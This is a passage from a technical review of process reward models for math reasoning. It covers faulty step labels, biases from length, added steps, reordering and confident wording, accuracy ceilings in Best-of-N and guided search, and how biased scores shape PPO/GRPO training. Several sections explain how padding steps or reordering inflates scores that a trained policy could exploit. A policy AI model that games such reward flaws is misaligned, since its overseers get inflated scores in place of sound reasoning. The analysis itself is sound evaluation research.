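Gains in answer selection were smaller. In Xie and colleagues' Best-of-8 test, the PRM with uncorrected labels picked the right answer 71.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the policy's single most likely response without a PRM. The corrected PRM reached 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%).

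Consensus filtering gives by far the highest F1, helped by a strong judge and much more data, but the resulting PRM is the same Qwen model that accepts 69.3% of the incorrect steps in PRMBench. On ProcessBench, that model locates the first error in 55% to 72% of flawed solutions, so how often it accepts wrong steps depends heavily on the kind of error. Filtering removes only the solutions on which the two labels disagree, so it keeps those on which both are wrong in the same way. The judge tends to accept plausible mistakes and completion-based labeling tends to accept repairable ones, so a mistake that is both can get a good label from each, and the PRM will learn to accept it.

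## What changes a step's score when its correctness stays the same?

Faulty labels help explain why PRMs give wrong steps too much credit, but they don't show which features of the text attract it. To find those features, researchers edit a solution without affecting whether its reasoning is right, then compare the PRM's scores for the two versions. If R is the score of the original and R′ the score of the edited version, the shift is

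ΔR = R′ − R

Both versions are equally correct, so ΔR should be close to zero unless the PRM is biased.

The reverse test breaks the reasoning but keeps the style. ΔR should then be strongly negative, and a score that barely falls means the PRM did not detect the errors. A PRM has to pass both tests, because one that gave every solution 0.9 would pass the first perfectly.

A change in score is evidence of bias only if the edit leaves correctness unchanged. A language model asked to reword a step may also fix a mistake in it, and swapping two steps may make the solution use a result before deriving it. In either case, a change in score would be justified.

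### Longer steps

Zheng and colleagues found that PRMs gave higher scores to longer versions of the same steps, and they say they are the first to show this length bias. They started from solutions that three language models had written to MATH problems and to varied grade-school problems. They lengthened the steps by repeating text and also by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 expand each step slightly. They told DeepSeek-V3 to keep the number of steps the same and leave any mistakes in place. If it had corrected mistakes, some of the longer steps might have deserved their higher scores. People then compared 300 rewrites with the originals and judged that 95.3% had kept their meaning.

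The result appears as a plot of scores against lengths for the DeepSeek rewrites. The accompanying text doesn't give the average size of the shift or name the PRM, so the finding is hard to compare with later ones.

Earlier evidence of length bias came from reward models that score whole responses. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted 4,000 responses and found a strong correlation between their length and the scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. But a correlation leaves open whether the longer responses were simply better. Zheng's team use a causal graph to separate the two possibilities. The text of a step determines both its length and its correctness, and each of these can affect the score:

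- text → correctness → score
- text → length → score

A step's length should affect its score only by affecting whether the step is correct. In ordinary data, this effect is hard to tell apart from a direct effect of length on the score, because very short steps often fail to state a valid argument. Lengthening a step without changing its meaning keeps its correctness the same, so any change in the score must come from something other than correctness.

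The graph also contains a "noise" term for features such as fluency. Let P(c, n, ℓ) be the score of a step with correctness c, noise n and length ℓ, and let a star mark a reference value. The total effect of all three is P(c, n, ℓ) − P(c\*, n\*, ℓ\*), and the effect of length alone is P(c\*, n\*, ℓ) − P(c\*, n\*, ℓ\*). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

P(c, n, ℓ) − P(c\*, n\*, ℓ)

Zheng and colleagues subtract the score of an equally long step without the original's correctness from the original step's score, and treat the remainder as the effect of correctness. But the noise also changes, from n to n\*, so the remainder still includes any credit for fluency. They call the influence of noise comparatively minor, but the length experiment doesn't test this. Lengthening a step by plain repetition would separate length from tone better than rewriting it does, though it would produce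 some very odd text.

### More steps, moved steps and confident words

A solution can also get longer by gaining steps. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested this and two other edits on five PRMs. For comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, graded each solution pass or fail.

They generated five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, then had a language model corrupt half of them by introducing one plausible error near the middle and making the later steps follow from it. Removing unusable cases left 4,687 solutions, which they labelled correct or incorrect by final answer. The first edit inserts steps that restate or check what the solution has already established. The second reorders steps that don't depend on one another, and the third adds confident words such as "clearly".

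Two numbers summarise the effect. *Correlation collapse* is the drop in the correlation between scores and correctness:

Δρ = ρ(score before, correctness) − ρ(score after, correctness)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. The *score-inflation rate* is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value. Raising every score by the same amount can produce a high inflation rate without changing the correlation. Shuffling scores among solutions can bring the correlation close to 0, even though the average score stays the same.

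The 10% threshold is relative, so the inflation rate mostly describes solutions that started with low scores. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts, but a solution that starts above 0.91 can't rise by 10% on a scale that ends at 1.

All five PRMs' step scores were averaged to give one score per solution, and the effect of extra steps on an average is simple to derive. Suppose a solution has k steps with mean score r̄, and the edit inserts m steps with mean score r̄ᵢₙₛ. The new mean is (k·r̄ + m·r̄ᵢₙₛ) / (k + m), so the change is

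ΔR = m / (k + m) × (r̄ᵢₙₛ − r̄)

The mean score rises exactly when the inserted steps score above the existing average. For example, four steps with scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.80 average 0.70. Adding two restatements at 0.95 each raises the mean to 0.78, an increase of 12%. Padding doesn't help under the minimum or product rules, since the minimum stays at 0.20 and the product falls from 0.13 to 0.12. This assumes that the original steps keep their scores, but a real PRM may score later steps differently because the inserted text now precedes them.

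The table gives the correlation collapse for each edit, then the score-inflation rate. Shihab and colleagues report no inflation rates for the Llama model.

| Model | Correlation before | Added steps | Reordered steps | Confidence words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
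| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B as judge | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Added steps inflate 47.6% of the Qwen PRM's solution scores, but this doesn't show that it misjudges any step. A perfect PRM would give a four-step solution with one error the scores 1, 1, 0 and 1, for a mean of 0.75. Adding two correct restatements would raise the mean to 0.83, and the solution would count as inflated even though every step score was right. Many of the inflated scores may therefore come from averaging. Shihab's team don't report separate rates for sound and corrupted solutions, which would help show how many do.

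Math-Shepherd's PRM responds differently to the same edit. Its mean score falls by 0.027, so it scores the restatements below the average of the surrounding steps, yet its scores still lose a third of their correlation with correctness. Extra text alone doesn't explain this, because neutral filler caused a drop of only 0.012. Added steps also caused a larger drop for the Qwen PRM on grade-school problems (0.108) than overall, as the formula predicts, because those solutions are shorter and each added step has a larger effect.

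The RLHFlow PRM's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness to begin with, so there was almost no correlation to lose. Its low figures are therefore not a sign of robustness. Adding steps raised the correlation to about 0.16.

Adding confidence words had little effect on the scores of any of the PRMs. Preference-trained reward models for whole responses seem more sensitive to tone. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on knowledge and reasoning questions, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The difference between the two kinds of model may come partly from the edits, because this test added doubt while the PRM test added confidence.

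### Why would the order of steps matter?

Reordering steps reduced the correlation by 40% for Math-Shepherd's PRM and by 28% for the Skywork PRM. But reordering also made solutions invalid more often than the other edits did. Three graduate researchers checked 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were invalid, compared with 3.6% for added steps and 1.1% for confidence words. At that rate, about 565 of the original 5,000 solutions would have an invalid reordering. Shihab and colleagues dropped only 313 solutions, some of them for other reasons, so at least 250 invalid reorderings probably remained in the data.

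A PRM should give a lower score to a sound solution whose steps no longer follow, which would lower the measured correlation. But if this were the main cause of the lower correlation, the scores of sound solutions should have dropped. In the plotted scores for Math-Shepherd's PRM, they mostly stay about the same, while the scores of corrupted solutions tend to rise.

The same plot doesn't fit the explanation in *EST-PRM*, which treats reordering as random noise added to the score. If the noise is unrelated to both correctness and the original score, the correlation shrinks to

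ρ after = ρ before × σ / √(σ² + σ_η²)

where σ is the spread of the original scores and σ_η the spread of the noise. To cut 0.381 to 0.229, the noise would need about 1.3 times the spread of the scores themselves. But a shift that raises wrong solutions and leaves sound ones alone isn't unrelated to correctness. It is overcredit, triggered by the order of the steps, and a policy could exploit it in a way that it could not exploit noise.

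It is less clear why a PRM would respond to order at all. PRMs judge steps in some positions more accurately than in others. The PRM in *ReARTeR* (2025), a system that looks up documents as it reasons, is less accurate on early steps, which its developers attribute to greater uncertainty at that stage. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) finds that an ordinary PRM, which reads from left to right, makes smaller errors towards the end, while one that reads the steps in reverse does better on the early ones. Context may be one reason, since a step moved later in the solution has more text before it when the PRM scores it. But neither study moves the same step to a different position, so early steps may just be harder to judge.

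### When the score ought to fall

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran both designs on the same PRMs. They used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench solutions, four that keep the meaning and four that damage the solution or its link to the question. They scored each response by its lowest step score for the Qwen PRM, because that model is meant to detect errors, and by its last step score for the Skywork PRM, because that model estimates the chance of success. The table shows the average change in response score.

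| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More verbose | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Less verbose | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The four harmless edits barely change the scores. For rewording and verbosity, the great majority of changes are smaller than 0.1 in either direction. Rearranging the words inside a step has little effect on the Skywork PRM's scores, even though moving whole steps had a large effect on those of a PRM from the same series in Shihab's test.

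Tiwari and colleagues report contradictory results for solutions paired with the wrong question. They write that the Skywork PRM reliably penalises these solutions, with most score changes near −0.8, while the Qwen PRM largely keeps its high scores. However, their averages show a larger drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). Given Skywork's mean and its published standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of the solutions can have dropped by 0.8 or more, so a drop of that size cannot be typical. The results do support a weaker version of the claim about Qwen, because an average drop of 0.32 is far too small for solutions that answer a different question, and many of them must have kept a high score. It remains unclear which PRM handles the swap better.

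An earlier study, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), also found that swapping the question moves the score too little. It altered the question in several ways and measured how far the final step's score moved in either direction. The tests mainly used a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, with 32 solutions per question. Removing the question moved the score least, pairing the solution with another question moved it moderately, and changing the numbers in the question moved it most. These three changes rank in the same order for the Qwen PRM in the table above.

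Removing the question hardly affected selection either. When the PRM chose among 16 solutions without the question, accuracy averaged 66.1% across four problem sets, compared with 66.5% with the question and 64.4% with no reward model. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it solves the problem.

A written solution usually repeats the facts it needs, so a careful human could also judge most of it without the question. Changing the numbers in the question makes the old solution wrong, so a good PRM should lower its score sharply. The failure is that substituting a completely unrelated question lowers the score less than changing a few numbers does. One plausible explanation is that these PRMs respond to contradictions. "He walks 3 miles" contradicts a question that says 8 miles, but it doesn't contradict anything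 in a question about the length of a rope.

When only the numbers in the question changed, Qwen's score fell by 0.85, even though the solution's text, and therefore its fluency, stayed the same. This is also evidence against the summary by Tiwari's team that PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning, because a fluency detector would have given the same score both times.

The results for unfounded assumptions are harder to interpret. In the published example, the added sentence introduces the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, then continues the same calculation. A PRM that checks each step should lower its score, and the Qwen PRM usually does, although a sizeable group of the damaged solutions keep their scores. But a PRM that estimates the chance of success need not lower its score much if the answer is still right. Skywork's drop of only 0.15 is a failure if the score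 is meant to measure correctness, but it may be quite accurate as a forecast of success.

### Do PRMs prefer longer steps?

Zheng's team found that wordier steps score higher, but Tiwari's team found that they don't. In Tiwari's results, average scores fell slightly both when solutions were made more verbose and when they were made less verbose. A PRM biased toward length should score the longer versions higher and the shorter ones lower, so the small drops look more like an effect of GPT-4o's rewriting than of length. Taking half the difference between the two changes cancels the rewriting effect and leaves a length effect of zero for Qwen and about +0.005 for Skywork.

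The edits probably don't explain the conflict. DeepSeek was instructed to expand each step only slightly, which is close to what GPT-4o did. Repeating a step word for word is a much cruder edit, but the plotted result doesn't depend on it.

A more likely explanation is that Zheng and colleagues compared the scores of single steps, while Tiwari and colleagues compared one score per response. Under the minimum rule, lengthening a step that isn't the weakest doesn't change the response's score unless it also affects the steps after it. Skywork's response score is the score of the last step, so a longer early step affects it only by influencing the end of the solution. Both PRMs could therefore prefer longer steps even if the response scores show little of that preference.

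The Qwen PRM's scores also had little room to rise. Its average drop of 0.85 for changed numbers requires original scores that averaged at least 0.85, and the original scores in the verbosity test were likely as high if it used similar solutions. Near the top of the scale, even a strong preference changes the score only slightly. Adding 1 to the log-odds, as much as PRM800K's whole base rate contributes, raises a score of 0.50 to 0.73 but a score of 0.98 only to 0.99. This explanation is weaker for Skywork, whose original scores may have been much lower.

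Small changes in score can affect selection more than they affect average scores, because Best-of-N keeps only the top-scoring response. In Zheng's selection test, half of the 16 candidates for each question were lengthened copies of the other half. On MATH problems solved by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Qwen PRM picked solutions averaging 595 tokens, or 331 after the team subtracted an estimate of the length effect. The drop suggests that the uncorrected PRM often chose the longer copy, although the correction includes a direct penalty on length, which would shorten the picks of even a PRM with no length preference. Math-Shepherd's PRM picked solutions averaging 459 tokens from the same candidates, so the preference, if there is one, isn't equally strong in every PRM.

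Real differences between models are quite possible, and among whole-response reward models they can be large. Fein and colleagues tested five such models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to grade-school problems. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, and the correct ones were either about 170 or about 480 words long. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but scored it above the incorrect one far more often when it was long. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long, sometimes scoring a short incorrect answer above it. Their developers had used training data curated to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

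The two teams' results on PRMs are therefore compatible. Zheng's experiment supports a length bias in the PRM they plotted, and their selection results suggest one in others, but their claim about "existing PRMs" in general is too broad. Tiwari's results rule out a large effect of wordiness on the response scores of two PRMs, but provide little evidence about single steps. The number of steps has a separate effect, because padding a solution with easy steps raises its average score even when the PRM has no length bias. Anyone who wants to penalise length should first check whether their own PRM favours longer or shorter text, because a penalty that helps one model could make another prefer short wrong answers.

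## What do wrongly credited steps cost when answers are selected by score?

In Best-of-N selection, an overcredited step does harm when it helps a wrong response beat the right ones. Agrawal and colleagues calculate how often this happens for the simplest kind of reward model, one that only accepts or rejects a whole response. They find a ceiling on accuracy that sampling more responses cannot raise.

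### The ceiling for a model that accepts or rejects

Suppose a share p of the policy's responses to a question are correct. The reward model accepts a correct response with probability 1 − FNR and an incorrect one with probability FPR. The share of all responses that it accepts is then

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

All accepted responses have the same score, so the system picks one of them at random. The chance that this pick is correct is

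ceiling = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

With N independent responses, the model rejects all of them with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, and the system must then choose a rejected response. This probability approaches zero as N grows, and accuracy approaches the ceiling. Extra responses increase the numbers of correct candidates and wrongly accepted ones by the same factor on average.

With p = 0.30 and the Qwen PRM's error rates on PRMBench (an FPR of 69.3% and an FNR of 4.3%), the ceiling is 0.287 / (0.287 + 0.485), or 37%. For the version retrained with PRISM, the rates are 47.1% and 12.7%, and the ceiling is 44%. These rates describe single steps, so applying them to whole responses is only an illustration. At the original model's rates, accuracy is 30% with one response, 36% with two and 37% with four, and sampling more responses adds almost nothing.

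The ceiling was known before this work. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described it in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* for programs that must pass a set of tests, and Iyengar (2026) derives the same formula with both error rates in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because they penalize accepted wrong programs. Accuracy itself can't fall as N increases in the accept-or-reject model, as long as it accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones.

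Real questions also differ in difficulty, which lowers the average ceiling. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average but almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested. If p were 0.60 for half the questions and zero for the rest, the two ceilings above would drop to 34% and 37%, and the retrained PRM's advantage would shrink from seven points to three.

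### Do false negatives only slow the search?

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives cap accuracy while false negatives merely delay it. Their proof of the second half sets the FPR to zero. Every accepted response is then correct, so the ceiling is 100% as long as the model accepts some correct responses. But none of the five models they measured has an FPR below 26%, and for any FPR above zero the formula gives a different answer. It is easiest to see in odds:

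odds at the ceiling = p / (1 − p) × (1 − FNR) / FPR

Halving the share of correct responses that the model accepts lowers the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the FPR. With p = 0.30 and an FPR of 69.3%, the ceiling is 38% when the FNR is zero and 24% when the FNR is 50%. At an FNR of 30.7%, the model accepts correct and incorrect responses at the same rate, so selection is no better than picking at random.

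PRISM's extra false negatives also lower the ceiling. If retraining had cut the FPR to 47.1% and left the FNR at 4.3%, the ceiling would be 47% instead of 44%.

For the Qwen PRM, it still makes sense to reduce false positives first, because removing all its false negatives would raise the ceiling by only one point. For GenPRM-7B, which rejects 48% of correct steps and accepts 26% of incorrect ones, it makes sense to reduce false negatives first. Removing them all would raise its ceiling from 46%, which is slightly above PRISM's, to 62%.

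### When the highest score wins

Most PRMs return a graded score, and the system keeps the response with the highest one. The FPR no longer determines the outcome, because it depends on a threshold that this selection doesn't use. A PRM that scored every wrong response 0.6 and every right one 0.9 would have an FPR of 100% at a threshold of 0.5, yet it would always choose a right response when one was available. Iyengar shows that as N grows, accuracy approaches the fraction of responses at the very top of the score range that are correct.

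Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct response and the best-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The best of N scores from such a curve lies at roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). If correct responses have the higher mean, they start with a lead. If incorrect ones have the wider spread, their best score climbs faster as N grows and eventually overtakes, at about

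N\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the means are one unit apart, the crossover comes at about 23 responses with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, and at about 260 with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3. Beyond the crossover, accuracy declines towards zero, even though a correct response still scores higher on average. So the accept-or-reject model can underestimate or overestimate how well a PRM with graded scores performs, depending on small differences at the top of the score range.

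It is less clear how often this happens with real reward models. Yano and colleagues used six outcome reward models to score 10,000 responses per problem. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as the number of candidate responses (N) grew.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found far fewer declines. They prove that Best-of-N can get worse as N grows only if the share of correct responses starts to fall among the highest-ranked ones. In public pools of 32 responses per prompt, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. They also generated 256 answers per problem on MATH-500 and GSM8K. None of four reward models showed a statistically supported drop when given both the question and the answer. One did when given only the answers to the MATH problems: its accuracy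 peaked at N = 4 and was six points lower at N = 256.

Pool size may explain part of the disagreement. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of responses has little effect until the pool approaches 1,000 responses, so results from pools of 32 or 256 can't rule out such a fault.

General theory allows for a decline but doesn't establish that one will occur in a given case. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) bounds Best-of-N's shortfall with two terms. One shrinks as N grows, because the pool is more likely to contain good responses. The other grows with N when the reward model makes errors. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) has a similar growing term, but it proves that Best-of-N is optimal up to a constant factor when the measure is how often its response beats a competing one.

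There is little evidence on how PRMs perform at large N. The large PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on human labels kept extending its lead over majority voting up to 1,860 samples. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tests PRMs at five values of N from 8 to 128 but reports only the average, which would hide a decline. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRISM beat the original PRM in Best-of-N tests, but they added up the scores of all solutions that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Several solutions with middling scores can then outweigh one with an inflated score, so these tests don't measure the ceiling in their theorem. None of these studies shows that Best-of-N accuracy falls as N grows under a PRM.

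### One wrong step in a long response

Under the minimum rule, a response passes a threshold only if every step does. If the PRM's errors on different steps are independent, then at an FPR of 69.3% and an FNR of 4.3%, a ten-step response with one wrong step passes with probability 0.957⁹ × 0.693, or 47%. A fully correct ten-step response passes with probability 0.957¹⁰, or 64%.

The table extends this to more wrong steps. Each ceiling applies when 30% of responses are correct and all the others contain the stated number of wrong steps.

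| Wrong steps out of ten | Original PRM: passes | Original PRM: ceiling | PRISM: passes | PRISM: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | – | 26% | – |
| 1 | 47% | 37% | 14% | 44% |
| 2 | 34% | 45% | 7% | 60% |
| 3 | 24% | 53% | 4% | 73% |

With one wrong step, the ceilings are the same as before for a response of any length. A right response and a wrong one each contain at least nine correct steps, and the chance of accepting those nine cancels out of the ratio. Additional wrong steps raise the ceiling, because each gives the PRM another chance to reject the response. Under the minimum rule, with independent errors, length alone does not lower the ceiling, although Agrawal and colleagues suggest that errors can accumulate over long chains.

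False negatives increase the number of samples needed more when responses are longer. At PRISM's rates, only 26% of correct ten-step responses pass, so it takes 25 responses to have a 99% chance that at least one passes. With the original PRM, it takes seven. At N = 4, the two would have almost the same accuracy, about 36%.

Independence is a generous assumption for a biased PRM. If a feature of the writing leads the PRM to credit one wrong step, and that feature recurs throughout the response, the PRM will probably credit the next wrong step too. Further mistakes then raise the chance of catching the response by less than the table implies.

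Under the mean rule, a wrong step that the PRM detects lowers the score less in a longer response. If correct steps score 0.9 and a detected wrong step scores 0.1, a ten-step response with one error averages 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a response with no errors. With 40 steps, the response with one error averages 0.88, and sound responses could easily differ from one another by more than that 0.02 gap. If the PRM overcredits the wrong step and scores it 0.9, the flawed response also averages 0.90.

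The choice between minimum and mean may matter little for final answers. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared six rules for turning step scores into a response score, using the Qwen PRM to choose among eight responses on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The last-step score gave 72.7% accuracy, the minimum 72.2%, the mean 72.1% and the product 72.0%, with no significant differences. The maximum gave 68.8% and the sum 67.6%, both significantly worse than the last step, as expected, since the maximum ignores every bad step and the sum rewards extra steps. At least one of the eight responses was right on 79.8% of problems, so even the best rule missed an available right answer on about 7%.

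### When a wrong step steers the search

In guided search, the PRM's step error rates apply directly because the search chooses one step at a time. Suppose 90% of the policy's proposed steps are correct, and the search picks at random among the many proposals the PRM accepts. By the ceiling formula, each chosen step is correct 92.6% of the time with the original PRM and 94.3% of the time with PRISM. The chance that ten consecutive steps are all correct is 46% with the original and 56% with PRISM, compared with 35% for the policy alone. The gap between the two PRMs grows from less than two percentage points per step to about ten over the full sequence, but the benefit of using either PRM over the policy alone also compounds.

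A false negative can cause a search that never backtracks to fail. If the policy proposes only one sound continuation and the search discards it because of a low score, the search cannot return to it.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse the effect of considering more candidates at each step of a search. A larger set is more likely to contain a step that can still lead to the right answer, but it also contains more dead ends that the PRM might score too highly. It may therefore not help when the policy seldom proposes good steps. Keeping several partial solutions gives some protection, because the search then fails only if that many dead ends outrank every good candidate. This protection is weaker when the PRM overrates a whole family of similar steps, so Joo and Klabjan keep partial solutions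 that score well but differ from one another. They report average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided search.

Their analysis treats a dead end as permanent, but real policies sometimes correct their mistakes. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) build correction into the search, which erases steps at random, guided by the scores. They show that without this erasing, small errors in step scores can add up over a long response. In one of their examples, though, every response is still valid and the accumulated error only makes some too common, so accuracy doesn't suffer. They also prove that errors don't accumulate if the scores are exactly right for a goal other than the intended one.

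In experiments, guided search has shown little advantage. In the comparison by Cinquin and colleagues, beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at each step, reached 71.9%, not significantly different from Best-of-8's 72.7%. Greedy search, which keeps only the top-scoring step, reached 71.6% with six candidates per step and 71.2% with 20. The extra candidates didn't help, though the difference is too small to count as a decline.

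One likely reason is that early scores are poor predictors of whether a solution will end correctly. The correlation between the PRM's score and a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect judge of steps would show some drop, since a solution can start well and fail later. A search still has to use those early scores to choose a branch.

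Yu, Li and Wang (2025) report the largest losses, in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on Math-Shepherd's labels and compared beam search with independent sampling. On GSM8K, beam search led by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution, but it had no lead left at 16 solutions and trailed by about five points at 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points. Generating more candidates while still keeping eight partial solutions did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

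These figures measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. Independent sampling has an advantage here because its solutions don't descend from the same few surviving branches. A system that must submit one answer would still have to pick a right one from the 32, perhaps with the same flawed PRM.

Yu and colleagues also examined failed searches, but only those guided by a model that predicts the final outcome. In 77% to 89% of these, the policy had produced partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer, but at some step the search discarded every such solution.

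## How does a biased step score distort learning under PPO, GRPO and RLHF?

Training on a PRM's scores changes the policy, so the kinds of steps the PRM overcredits can become more common in all later responses. This doesn't happen when the PRM only selects answers or guides a search, because the policy stays the same. The size of the increase depends on the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point and the rule that turns step scores into advantages.

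### How far an inflated score can move a policy

RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the policy as it stood before this training began. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's. Agrawal and colleagues write the objective for a single step:

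maximise: average score − β × KL(policy, reference)

The weight β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(step) = π_ref(step) × exp(score / β) / Z

Here π_ref(step) is the step's probability under the reference model, π\*(step) is its probability under the best possible policy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z disappears when we compare two candidate steps, a and b:

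π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((score of a − score of b) / β)

If the PRM scores a wrong step 0.3 too high and β is 0.1, the odds of that step rise by a factor of exp(3), or about 20.

Suppose the reference model writes a sound step 80% of the time and a flawed one 20%. If the PRM scores them 0.9 and 0.6, the best policy writes the sound step 80 times as often as the flawed one, which leaves the flawed step at about 1%. If the PRM overcredits the flawed step by 0.3, both score 0.9 and the flawed step stays at 20%. The bias preserves a mistake that a better PRM would have nearly eliminated. Scoring the sound step 0.3 too low would have the same effect, because only the difference between the scores matters.

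A PRM that ranks correct steps above incorrect ones moves the policy in the right direction but may not move it far enough, although Agrawal and colleagues infer that this ranking is all a PRM needs. If the reference model prefers a flawed step to a sound one by nine to one, and the PRM scores the sound step 0.05 higher, the policy still chooses the flawed step 85% of the time when β is 0.1. The sound step becomes more likely only if its score is higher by more than β × ln 9, or 0.22.

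A larger β limits the damage from overcredit, but it weakens correct distinctions just as much. At β = 0.3, an error of 0.3 multiplies the odds by only 2.7, and so does a justified difference of 0.3. Developers often choose much smaller weights. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used 0.001 to train models on PRM scores. At that weight, a difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds by exp(300), so the best policy would put practically all its probability on the highest-scoring option. Real training moves toward that optimum but stops long before reaching it.

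The KL term can also help preserve correct reasoning that the policy rarely produces. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, study a toy model in which each reasoning step is a move through a tree. Familiar routes solve most questions of a given type, but a few questions can be solved only by a rare route. They prove that PPO and GRPO without a KL term drive the probability of the rare routes towards zero, and that a KL term helps to preserve them. Their proof assumes accurate advantages, so a policy can lose rare correct reasoning even when no reward is wrong. They warn that the result may not apply directly to large models.

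Agrawal and colleagues write that the dependence on exp(score / β) also applies to PPO and GRPO. For PPO with a KL penalty, the optimum has the same form, but with the response's total reward in place of one step's score. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so β is no longer on the same scale as the raw scores, and the factor of 20 doesn't apply. Some GRPO runs also set β to zero, which makes the formula divide by zero.

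In RLHF with outcome reward models, the best-known example of this distortion is length bias. *Loose lips sink ships* describes how a reward model that favours long responses leads PPO to produce longer responses without more useful information. A PRM scores each step, and the sequence of scores creates additional problems.

### Later steps count too

The single-step formula ignores everything that follows the step. PPO maximises the total reward over a response, so a step's prospects depend on its own score and on the scores it makes possible later. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, give the matching condition for single tokens, and it holds for steps as well:

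β × ln(π\*(step) / π_ref(step)) = score + V(after) − V(before)

V, the value of a position in the solution, is the total reward the best policy can expect from there on, minus the KL penalties it will incur. V(before) is the same for every candidate step, so the odds between candidates depend on each step's score plus its V(after).

Crediting a step with later scores as well as its own can soften a bias or compound it. Suppose the PRM scores a flawed step 0.3 too high and each of the next two steps 0.15 too low because they build on the flaw. If the rest of the solution is fixed, the errors cancel and the flawed step gains nothing. Now suppose a certain writing style earns an extra 0.1 per step, and one step in this style leads to three more. At β = 0.1, the single-step formula gives a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7, but over all four steps the factor is exp(4), or about 55. A bias too small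 to notice in any one score can therefore greatly affect the policy if the feature behind it persists through the response.

### Why a sum favours extra steps

PPO estimates these prospects from sampled responses. The return from step t is the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives the usual form of the PPO reward, in which each token also pays a KL penalty of β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. PPO's second model, called the value function, predicts the return from each position. In its simplest form, the advantage is the return minus this prediction:

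Aₜ = Gₜ − V(position before step t)

As with the sum rule in answer selection, every extra step with a positive score raises the total. Discounting shrinks the gain from extra steps but does not remove it. With γ = 0.9, three steps scored 0.9 each total 2.4, and six total 4.2.

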